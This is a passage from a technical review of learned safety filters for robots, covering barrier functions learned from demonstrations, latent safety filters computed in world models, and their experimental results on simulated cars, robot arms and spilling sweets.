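| Ensemble, best threshold | 42.88% | 52.7 | 78.60% | 42.8 |

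The barrier led to fewer collisions than the strictest likelihood filter in both tests, and in the driving test it changed the policy's actions far less. A likelihood filter requires the policy to act like the demonstrators all the time, even in the middle of an empty corridor, whereas a barrier intervenes only when B is falling too fast. The likelihood filter had the advantage of a behaviour-cloning model that read the simulation's true state, but when none of its 200 random actions was acceptable, it let the policy's original action through, which may account for some of its collisions.

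The percentages measure time, not the number of crashes. In navigation, they also include time the robot's centre spent outside the room. Each filter had 20 runs per test, and 1.56% of the driving time is about 16 seconds out of 1,000. That could be one car stuck against a wall or brief scrapes in many runs.

The navigation test was also easier than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers checked that the robot had neither touched the obstacle nor left the room before adding a recording to the data. The network never saw this collision rule, but the researchers could state it explicitly, so the test did not involve a property that nobody could write down. Second, the robot's actions set its velocity directly, so it could stop at once. Checking for collisions was therefore enough to keep out states from which a collision was unavoidable.

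The researchers collected the car's data by hand because the car could not stop instantly. The driving result is therefore better evidence that the method can learn from human judgement about which situations are still recoverable. But the property was still avoiding walls, which is easy to specify.

### When unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

The loss does not distinguish between actions that the demonstrators avoided because they were dangerous and actions that they never needed. Consider a state that turns up both in the recordings, with frequency p, and among the contrastive samples, with frequency q. With equal weights and margins of 0.1, the first two terms contribute

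p[0.1 − B]⁺ + q[0.1 + B]⁺.

For B between −0.1 and 0.1, this changes with B at the rate q − p. If p is larger, the best B is 0.1 and the state counts as safe. If q is larger, the best B is −0.1 and the state counts as unsafe. Ignoring the third term, B therefore depends only on whether the recordings or the artificial examples are more common at that state.

The classifier in inverse constraint learning also compares two frequencies, but its negative examples come from a policy that pursues the demonstrator's reward without any constraint. If that policy visits states that the demonstrator never does, danger is a reasonable explanation. There is no such reason to infer danger when the negative example is just a random action that the demonstrator was unlikely to take.

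Suppose all the recorded drivers coast at 10 m/s when they are 50 m from the wall. Full braking is an unlikely action there, and one 0.05-second step of full braking produces a contrastive sample at 49.5 m and 9.7 m/s. This state is safer than anything in the recordings. But if few drivers passed through it, training pushes B to −0.1 there, and the filter then prevents early braking. Recording a wider variety of drivers would fix this case. The random actions in the navigation data had a similar effect, since they probably covered most of what the robot could safely do.

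Results are weaker when the data is less convenient, as in Yang and Sibai's quadrotor test. *V-OCBF* (2025) criticises the method's reliance on behaviour-cloning likelihood, which limits coverage when demonstrations do not span the whole safe set. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) instead scores unfamiliar states lower than nearby familiar ones without labelling them unsafe.

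The opposite error, treating unsafe behaviour as safe, is harder to notice. If every recorded driver on a motorway follows the car in front by half a second, the method will treat tailgating as safe. B may be negative at a two-second gap because the data contain no examples of one, and the filter could then stop a more careful policy from dropping back. More recordings of the same drivers would reinforce the mistake. Requiring that the demonstrations contain no doomed states would not necessarily exclude these recordings, since nobody crashed and the drivers might have been able to stop in time if the car ahead had braked.

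When a property is hard to specify, the choice of recordings effectively specifies it. For example, someone who wants a car to keep a comfortable distance must remove the uncomfortable drives, which requires the same judgement as labelling them. But they can judge a whole drive at once, which may take much less work than labelling every moment.

### Guarantees for learned barriers

Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee forward invariance for any particular set, even if the recordings are well chosen. Training encourages the barrier conditions at separate points, and the system can drift out of the region covered by the data even when the quadratic program is satisfied at every step.

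An earlier method, from *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), provably learns a valid barrier if the dynamics are known and control-affine, certain smoothness conditions hold, and the samples are dense enough. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), the source of the ROCBF method in the earlier comparison, describes the proof as an argument about Lipschitz continuity and covering numbers. A Lipschitz continuous quantity has a maximum rate of change, and a covering number is the number of small regions needed to cover a larger one.

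Suppose the barrier condition holds with a margin of 0.02 at every sample, and the quantity it constrains changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, where distance means the largest change in any coordinate. The condition then holds everywhere within 0.02 of each sample. Covering a range of 1 unit takes 25 samples, since each covers a stretch 0.04 wide. With two state variables, this takes 25², or 625, samples, and with six it takes about 244 million.

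The computation needed for the proof therefore grows quickly with the number of variables. Castañeda and colleagues add that these methods do not apply to camera images, and that their procedure for finding the edge of the data does not scale to large data sets. Contrastive samples avoid the scaling problem because they do not require finding the edge explicitly. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) provides only a probabilistic guarantee for barriers learned from expert demonstrations.

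Lyapunov density models are also meant to keep a system close to the training data, but they work out the consequences of each action differently. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes them as combining a density model, which estimates how common a state or action is in the training data, with a Lyapunov function, which accounts for where the system will go next.

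Suppose one action takes the system to a state with data density 0.5, from which it can reach only states with density 0.01. Another takes it to a state with density 0.2 and lets it stay there. A filter that requires a density of at least 0.1 at the next state accepts both actions. A Lyapunov density model instead scores each action by the lowest density the system will reach under the best later actions. The scores are 0.01 and 0.2, so a filter with the same threshold rejects the first action. The model computes these scores with the recursion for the safety value function V, using data density in place of a margin.

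*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) shows that controllers based on a correct Lyapunov density model are guaranteed to stay in-distribution, where a plain density model would fail. But the model has to be learned from the same limited data, and the paper analyses the resulting error separately. Compared with the in-distribution barrier, this approach relies more on the mathematics to account for future states, but it still cannot distinguish a rare safe state from a rare dangerous one.

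### Adding labelled failures

A few recordings of failure can provide information that safe demonstrations lack. In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) train a "control barrier transformer" on both. The transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, here processes a sequence of observations and actions. It first learns to imitate safe driving. The researchers then freeze it and train two more networks, one to score the current state and one to predict the next state's score.

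Somebody marks each of their recordings as safe or unsafe, which leaves open how to label the moments before a crash. The barrier condition here requires each score to be at least a fixed fraction of the one before, say 90%. A positive score can then shrink but never become negative, so a recording that begins safely and ends in a crash must break the condition somewhere. Meng and colleagues label only the final state as unsafe, count the early part of the recording as safe, and leave a stretch before the crash unlabeled so that the score can fall there. In one of their examples, it falls over about 20 time steps before the collision.

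In a simulated racing game, training used 1,000 recordings from one track, and testing used 128 runs. The imitating policy crashed in every run on its own and in none with the barrier. With the barrier, it also never crashed on a second track that was not in the training data, but it crashed in 61.7% of runs on a third.

The most useful experiment for comparison with Castañeda and colleagues varied the number of unsafe recordings:

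| Share of the unsafe recordings used | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 5.47% |
| 10% | 3.91% |
| 25% | 1.56% |
| 50% | 3.91% |
| 100% | 0.78% |

The barrier had no effect when trained without unsafe recordings, because this method doesn't generate contrastive samples to replace them. Adding a small number of recordings of real failures eliminated most of the crashes. In a second simulation, of a car with a laser scanner in an office building, 106 unsafe recordings were enough for the method to outperform all the others Meng and colleagues compared it with.

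Meng and colleagues also changed the definition of safety by labelling every straight stretch of driving as unsafe. After they retrained only the scoring networks, the car weaved down straight corridors. This rule is artificial and easy to write down, but the experiment suggests that people who disagree about a property could share one driving model, with a separate barrier trained on each person's labels. The method gives no safety guarantee, and they warn that its scores may be wrong on unfamiliar data.

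Two papers from 2026 keep the three-term loss but take their unsafe states from a simulator. In *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm reaches through a crowd of bottles. It may push them but must not tilt any bottle by more than 15°. The network scores the safety of one bottle at a time, and the filter uses the lowest score. This allowed the researchers to train with four bottles and test with up to 40.

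Jin and colleagues' first model learned an overly cautious barrier from a cautious demonstrator. The data came from a policy that stepped back whenever a bottle neared the limit, so the barrier treated passable gaps as blocked and the robot froze. To correct this, they returned to simulated states where the barrier function B was close to zero, tried the action that B rated safest for up to four steps, and relabelled the states according to what happened. The "safe" label then depended partly on whether the robot could recover, which the original recordings did not show. After 47 rounds, the robot could push its way through the gaps.

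With 4 and 10 bottles, the refined version with the larger safety margin never exceeded the tilt limit. In the failed runs with 20 and 40 bottles, the average maximum tilt was between 17° and 19°, compared with more than 45° for a robot that pushed straight ahead. The refinement needs a simulator in which bottles can fall over harmlessly, and a tilt limit that it can check. For the bag of Skittles, a person would have to inspect the outcome of each new attempt.

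*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) tests whether the barrier condition adds anything once labelled collisions are available. Ravula and Ramesh plan the motion of a simulated seven-joint arm in a learned latent space. One version steers away from states that a classifier rates as likely collisions, and the other uses a barrier. With a single fixed obstacle, the barrier version reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings.

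They also measured the effect of γ, which the theory leaves to the designer. Their γ is a constant α times B, so α is the largest fraction of B that one planning step may use up. In the fixed-obstacle test:

| α | Reached the target | Avoided collision | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.20 | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

At α = 0, the barrier value B cannot decrease, so the planner stalls near the obstacle. At α = 1, a single step can reduce B to zero. This would still be safe if B were exact and the filter enforced the condition exactly, but the correction relies on a linear approximation that fails for large steps.

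When the obstacles varied in position, height and width, the success rate fell to 33.0%. The older classifier-based planner had reached 70.5% in matching scenarios, so the barrier's advantage did not extend to the general task. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the result to the larger number of inputs and to training the decrease condition on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles, since the corrected planner visited different states.

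During planning, B averaged about −0.28 before correction, so the arm was often already on the unsafe side of the barrier. At α = 0.05, the condition requires only that B rise to about −0.26, which still predicts a collision. Ravula and Ramesh suggest collecting new training steps from the corrected planner, so that the barrier is trained on the states where it will be used.

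## Training a safety value function in a learned world model

The moments before a crash are the hardest part of a recording to label, and Meng and colleagues left them unlabeled. The safety value function V doesn't need these labels. Given a margin function and a model of the dynamics, it can be computed recursively to identify the states from which failure is already unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin function and the dynamics model from camera recordings, then compute V inside the learned model. They call the result a latent safety filter.

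### From visible failures to doomed states

The first step is to train a world model on recordings of images and actions. As with the in-distribution barrier, one network encodes each image as a latent state z and another predicts the next latent state. Training compares the predictions with the recordings, so nobody has to label the data. The recordings don't need to show good behaviour. Random motions are useful because they show the results of actions a competent person would never take. Some recordings must contain failures, or the model will not learn to predict them.

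Next, people mark which images show a failure, and a classifier ℓ learns to give those images negative scores. Its loss has the same form as the first two terms of the in-distribution barrier's loss, but the negative examples are real failures. For the bag of sweets, the labeller only had to find the first frame in each recording that showed a sweet on the table. Earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failures. The paper's lead author labelled 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours, at about seven seconds each.

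The classifier is the margin function, and a third network learns V through trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Each trial starts from the latent state of a recorded image. The world model predicts the results of a series of actions, and training moves V towards the value given by the recursion. These predicted sequences are called imagined rollouts because no robot moves. In the car experiment below, they last 25 steps, since longer ones drift away from anything in the recordings. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest V, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from a bad situation.

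The world model and V both learn by self-supervision, from the recordings and the recursion respectively. Only the classifier needs labels. (In their two simulated tests, Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model, so there the labels also influenced the latent state.)

In one simulated recording, a robot arm knocks over two blocks. The classifier marks only the last step, step 28, as a failure, because the blocks haven't fully fallen until then. But V is already negative at step 14, when they begin to tip. Nobody labelled failure as unavoidable at step 14; V is negative there because the recursion propagated the failure back from step 28.

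In use, the filter predicts the next latent state under the policy's proposed action. If the value V of that state exceeds a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. In theory the threshold should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows that value functions learned this way are unsuitable for a smoother, barrier-style filter.

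### Why training discounts the future

The recursion V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } is a flawed training signal because it can have more than one solution. For a parked car with a margin of 1, whose best action is to stay where it is, the equation becomes V = min { 1, V }. The correct answer, V = 1, satisfies it, but so do V = 0 and V = −5. A network could therefore satisfy the equation perfectly and still predict that the parked car cannot avoid failure. The true value function is always the largest solution, but training that only reduces the mismatch between the two sides does not favor it over the others.

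Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the function γ(B) in the barrier condition. For the parked car, the equation is V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Fisac and colleagues (2019). *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that one can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

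The discounted equation has a unique solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. Repeating the update therefore converges to the same solution from any starting guess.

The cost is that distant failures count for less. Suppose a system is certain to fail in k steps whatever it does, and the margin is 1 at every state before the failure and −1 from then on. At the failure itself, V = −1. One step earlier,

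V₁ = (1 − γ) + γ(−1) = 1 − 2γ,

and each further step back again multiplies the distance between V and 1 by γ. So k steps before the failure,

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

| Steps before certain failure | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.46 | −0.999 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.999 |
| 7 | +0.04 | −0.999 |
| 20 | +0.76 | −0.996 |

With γ = 0.9, a state seven steps from certain failure has a positive V, so a filter that checks the sign would classify it as safe. Raising the threshold to 0.3 extends the warning to only nine steps. The example is close to practice, because Nakamura and colleagues squash the classifier's output to between −1 and 1 in the robot-arm experiments.

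If the equation is solved exactly, this error can only raise V, because the discount mixes in some of the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin still to come. The error can therefore cause a doomed state to be classified as safe, but not a safe state as doomed.

Setting γ very close to 1 largely removes the problem. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.9999, which keeps the sign correct up to 6,931 steps before failure, or more than seven minutes at the real robot's 15 steps per second. But each update is guaranteed to remove only 0.01% of the remaining error, so halving the error could take about 6,900 full updates. Later work from the same group starts with γ = 0.85 and raises it to 0.9999 during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another version of the equation that provably converges faster. *Reachability-Preserving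 Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops a discounted equation meant to keep the original meaning of V.

Random predictions from the world model, as in the two simulated tests, are a separate source of optimism because the equation then averages V over the possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of leading to V = 1 and a 10% chance of leading to V = −1 scores 0.8, well above the threshold. Nakamura and colleagues mention the option of using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

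### Tests on a car, blocks and sweets

In the first test, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. It can steer but not brake. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre can no longer avoid it once it is within about half a metre of the edge. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random steering, each with an overhead image and the car's heading at every step, and took the failure labels from the simulator. They compared the resulting V with the true unsafe set, which can be computed on a grid, and with a V trained by reinforcement learning on the car's exact position and the true dynamics.

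| Share of all states | V from images | V from true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, called safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Safe, called unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, called unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe, called safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The F1 score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe states that the method finds. It penalizes missed dangers and false alarms similarly, so it doesn't show how often each version misses a danger. The version trained on images missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, while the one with perfect information missed 5%. But the image-trained version had a slightly worse safety policy, which avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was possible, compared with 246 for the policy with perfect information.

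Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. V now marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but other gaps make it too permissive, as the experiments on uncertainty below show.

In the second test, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. The policy had trained with a penalty for knocking them over but still did so in 18 of 50 trials. The comparison method, SQRL, uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the discounted risk of failure, and its filter intervenes when that risk is above a cutoff.

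| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, cutoff 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, cutoff 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The drop from 18 failures to 10 is encouraging, but it could have occurred by chance in 50 trials. The stronger result is that the latent filter reduced failures without stopping the arm from finishing, whereas SQRL became almost useless when its cutoff was halved. Nakamura and colleagues report only one threshold for their own filter, so the table doesn't show whether it is less sensitive to the threshold than SQRL.

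The third test used the bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of someone lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of a spill. The policy to be filtered imitated demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. When the bag was unsealed, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills lost a single sweet each, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents.

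Even with the filter, the policy spilled in more than a quarter of the runs, counting a single fallen sweet as a spill. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped one sweet in one of 15 runs, both with and without the filter. This is weak evidence about whether the filter is too cautious, because it rarely needs to intervene when a policy already lifts the bag well.

The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm through a virtual-reality headset. When the operator pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter overrode the motion and kept the sweets in. When the operator swung the bag from side to side by that end, the filter only slowed the movement. It did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by the open end. Nakamura and colleagues present these as examples and report no rates.

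Finally, they replayed a recording that ends in a spill, using bags and a tablecloth absent from the training data. The filter prevented a spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, gives similar latent states to bags that look alike, so the world model wrongly predicts that M&M's bags will move like Skittles bags.

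### States the world model cannot predict

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of how a learned model can fail to predict a danger. A simulated car has to stay out of a rectangular region, but none of the training recordings show a car inside it. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe spot elsewhere. The imagined rollout contains no failure, so V is high and the filter lets the car drive in.

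They solve this by treating an unpredictable outcome as a failure. They train several extra networks, five for the robot arm and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network starts from different random settings and predicts an outcome and how much it may vary. The networks' predictions should be similar where the data are plentiful.

The method has to separate disagreement among the networks from ordinary randomness. If all five networks predict that a block will slide 2 cm, give or take 1 cm, the outcome is noisy but their predictions agree. If each confidently predicts a different distance, the data probably don't cover this situation. The method pools the five predictions, measures the spread of the result, and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. The difference, u, is near zero in the first case and large in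 the second.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for too much disagreement using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates on held-out data. For a robot playing Jenga, they took 30 recordings that the networks had not trained on and found, in each, the level of u that only 10% of the steps exceed. They used the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold ε. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps stay below ε. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not the reverse, because there are no examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate on.

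The margin function then becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

with κ a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above the threshold. The rest of the method is unchanged, so the recursion also marks as unsafe any state from which the robot can't avoid ending up somewhere unpredictable.

Like the in-distribution barrier, this filter treats anything unfamiliar as unsafe, but it accepts an unusual action if the networks predict similar results for it. The training data can also include real failures, which the classifier identifies separately.

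Seo and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car, with 1,000 safe recordings and no failures. Using disagreement alone, they identified the unsafe set with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 0.5). A method that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar scored 0.78 because, as in the earlier car example, the model moves the car to a spot that looks normal. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

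They then had the car avoid a round obstacle and varied the data. They started with 1,000 recordings from an expert who never entered the unsafe set, and added different numbers of recordings of random driving, some of which ended in collisions.

| Random recordings added | Balanced accuracy, plain latent filter | Balanced accuracy, uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
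| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With careful recordings alone, the plain filter is no better than guessing. With 500 random recordings, it performs as well as the uncertainty-aware filter, so the uncertainty check makes up for missing data about failures and adds no measurable benefit once there is enough. Seo and colleagues also tested the filters trained with 50 random recordings by starting the car in 181 difficult but safe positions, where it was pointing at the obstacle. The plain filter's safety policy avoided a collision from 63% of these positions, and the uncertainty-aware filter's policy did so from 82%.

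A harder simulation has a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model had 3,000 recordings, and each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
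| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Same, with noise not separated out | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The uncertainty check led to a third fewer failures than the plain filter, but most of the runs it kept from failing went unfinished rather than succeeding. It also overrode the policy about five times as often. These drawbacks would be worth accepting when a failure is as serious as dropping a patient, but may not be when it only means dropping a block.

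The recordings for this test came from the policy in the table. Seo and colleagues also filtered a different policy, which had learned by imitation. The plain filter raised that policy's failure rate from 44% to 51%, probably because the policy got into situations that the recordings did not cover, where V was unreliable. The uncertainty-aware filter cut failures to 15%, although 28% of runs did not finish.

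Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter in place. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with the uncertainty-aware one, even though the plain filter had a higher threshold to make it intervene earlier. The replayed actions don't adapt when the filter intervenes, so this test measures whether the filter prevents a collapse, not whether the robot can still finish the task.

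The filter itself can become unreliable, so the robot stops and waits for a person if the networks' predictions differ too much on the outcome of even the safety policy's action. In the Jenga setup, the robot kept working after a change in the target block's colour, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the recordings.

The networks can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the encoder gives a stiff M&M's bag nearly the same latent state as a soft one, all the networks may make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the whole filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a filter has to make the same decision about any two situations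 that share a latent state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) looks at how to adapt the safety analysis when the imagined futures turn out to be wrong.

### Naming a constraint with an image

A latent safety filter enforces only the constraint its classifier learned. If a household robot's owner wants it to keep crumbs off a different part of the table, someone has to label new images and retrain V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) trains a single filter that takes the constraint as an input. The user supplies a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as crumbs in the forbidden area, and the filter keeps the robot away from anything too similar.

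The margin is now the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the latent state of the user's picture. Two images can be similar in the raw latent space for reasons unrelated to the constraint, so a small network, the failure projector, learns to keep only the relevant features. It trains on pairs of images labeled with similarity scores. For a simulated car, the score is highest when the car is in the same place in both images and falls as the distance between the two positions grows.

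V takes the current state and the constraint as inputs. During training, each imagined rollout uses a random image from the recordings as its constraint, so V learns about many constraints without anyone choosing them in advance.

Agrawal and colleagues again use conformal prediction to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. People, or in the simulation a distance rule, mark which pairs should count, and the method picks a threshold that catches a chosen share of them. The threshold can change without retraining, because subtracting a constant from every margin lowers both sides of the recursion by the same amount, so V falls by that constant.

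The simulated car test compared the adaptable filter, evaluated with 50 different constraint images, with an ordinary latent filter trained for one obstacle in the centre. Their F1 scores were 0.971 and 0.980 respectively. Starting from 250 safe states, the adaptable filter's safety policy avoided failure in 92.4% of cases and the fixed filter's in 90.8%. Adaptability therefore reduced performance very little in this test. Without the projector, the adaptable filter misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe.

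But the projector's output can't replace the full latent state. It keeps the car's position and discards its heading, which is enough to tell whether the car has failed but not whether it is about to fail. When V received only the projected state and constraint, the share of starts from which the car stayed safe fell to 50.4%.

Changing the calibration labels changed the size of the forbidden region as intended. When Agrawal and colleagues defined "the same failure" as being within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. But the car still entered the region in roughly one run in ten.

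They also had a real arm sweep small chocolates across a table with a brush. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings and the projector on 300 of those, labelled by the chocolates' position in the image. They then replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden areas, each specified by a picture. With the filter on, the chocolates were inside the forbidden area less than 2% of the time. Three ordinary filters, each trained for one area, could not handle arbitrary constraints. When a picture showed an area between two of the trained ones, the adaptable filter flagged it as unsafe, but none of the three ordinary filters did.

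The user now has very little to do, but someone has already decided what a picture means. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean "nothing in this corner", "no chocolate on the table" or "don't leave the brush there". The filter treats it as a constraint on position because the projector's training scores measured position. In both experiments, an engineer could therefore have written the constraint as a distance. For a property such as "looks about to spill", people would have to score the similarity of many pairs of images, and Agrawal and colleagues list the need for such detailed labels as a limitation. They also assume that the user's picture resembles something in the recordings. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works on letting users state the constraint in words, which could distinguish the three meanings of the chocolate photograph.

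## Changing the policy in training or correcting it in use

The filters described so far correct a finished policy while it runs. A builder can also use a learned constraint earlier, by penalising violations during training, so that the finished policy needs little or no correction.

When the braking car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the condition dB/dt ≥ −B requires braking at 5 m/s² or harder. A filter enforces that minimum whatever the policy proposes. With a training penalty, how hard the policy learns to brake depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Suppose the policy loses 1 point for each m/s² of braking, because braking slows the trip, and λ points for each unit of violation. Each extra m/s² of braking reduces the violation by 1.67, so the best policy brakes at 5 m/s² if λ is above 0.6, but coasts and incurs the penalty if λ is below 0.6.

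The fourth chapter of Castaneda Garcia-Rozas's dissertation shows that correctly scaled penalties make the best policy put safety first, then stability, then low effort. The main test has a simulated two-legged robot walk across randomly spaced stepping stones, with limbs three times as heavy as its original controller assumes. After 200 seconds of simulated practice, the trained policy completed 93 of 100 ten-step walks, compared with 26 for the original controller. The policy still failed in seven walks even though the constraint was known and engineers had written the barrier function by hand from the distance between stones.

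| | Constraint trained into the policy | Constraint enforced by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None without a separate check of the finished network | Safety, if the constraint and dynamics are right and the filter always finds a permitted action |
| Work at each step | Only the policy's own calculation | An extra check, and often a search for a better action |
| Switching to another policy | Needs new training | Possible if the constraint is accurate for the new policy's states and actions |
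| Constraint turns out to be wrong | Retrain the policy | Replace the constraint and keep the policy |

When the constraint is learned, filters have less of an advantage in the first row than it seems, because their guarantee usually depends on an unverified barrier. A filter also reacts only to what the policy proposes, whereas a policy trained under the constraint can learn to take another route.

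### Sending the barrier's gradients into the policy

*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) starts with a conventional controller that heads for a goal but may hit obstacles. A transformer takes as input the last 12 observations and the actions between them. One part of it, the actor, adds a correction to the controller's action. Another part predicts how the state will change, so the system can simulate the next six steps, or 0.18 seconds.

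During training, a separate network called the barrier critic scores each imagined observation. The barrier condition requires each score to be at least 70% of the one before. If the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the first step passes, but the second falls short by 0.08, because 70% of 0.4 is 0.28. Training then calculates how a small change in the actor's correction would alter the predicted motion, and through it the critic's scores and the shortfall, and adjusts the actor to shrink the shortfall.

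The actor also learns from a "safety teacher", an optimisation program that uses the simulator's true dynamics. The teacher looks for the smallest change to the conventional controller's actions that meets the condition over all six steps, and the actor learns to copy the first of the resulting corrections. Neither the critic nor the teacher runs after training.

The critic trains on a version of the three-term barrier loss. The simulator labels a state unsafe if it is a collision, and safe if no collision occurs in the next 32 steps. States shortly before a collision get no label.

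Chauhan and Garg compared the trained policy with their own implementation of Meng and colleagues' barrier transformer, which corrects actions during use, and with a planner that uses a known model to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Each entry gives the percentage of 96 simulated runs that had no collision, then the percentage that also reached the goal.

| System | BarrierFormer | Barrier transformer with correction | Online planner |
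|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot with inertia | 100 / 97.9 | 72.9 / 68.8 | 99.0 / 95.8 |
| Car | 97.9 / 93.8 | 64.6 / 21.9 | 97.9 / 94.8 |
| Drone | 94.8 / 89.6 | 91.7 / 88.5 | 93.8 / 93.8 |
| Time per step | About 5 µs | 7–9 µs | 2,800–9,300 µs |

The saving in time is large compared with the planner but irrelevant compared with the other transformer, since the robots act only once every 30,000 µs. The safety results also don't isolate the effect of moving the constraint into training, because BarrierFormer collected new experience in the simulator as it learned and looked further ahead. When Chauhan and Garg trained it to look only one step ahead, the point robot avoided collisions in 84.4% of runs. Looking six steps ahead raised this to 100%, and that gain accounts for more than half of BarrierFormer's lead over the other transformer.

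This constraint was also known. The simulator had the position of every obstacle and could label any number of new collisions as the policy changed.

### Using a barrier to judge imitation

Adversarial imitation learning trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, allow the discriminator only one form:

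D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)).

The discriminator scores a step from state s to state s′ by the amount by which it satisfies the barrier condition. With α(h) = 0.3h, a step from h = 0.5 to h = 0.4 scores 0.05, and a step from 0.5 to 0.2 scores −0.15. The discriminator can learn only the function h, so training it to recognise the expert also produces a candidate barrier function.

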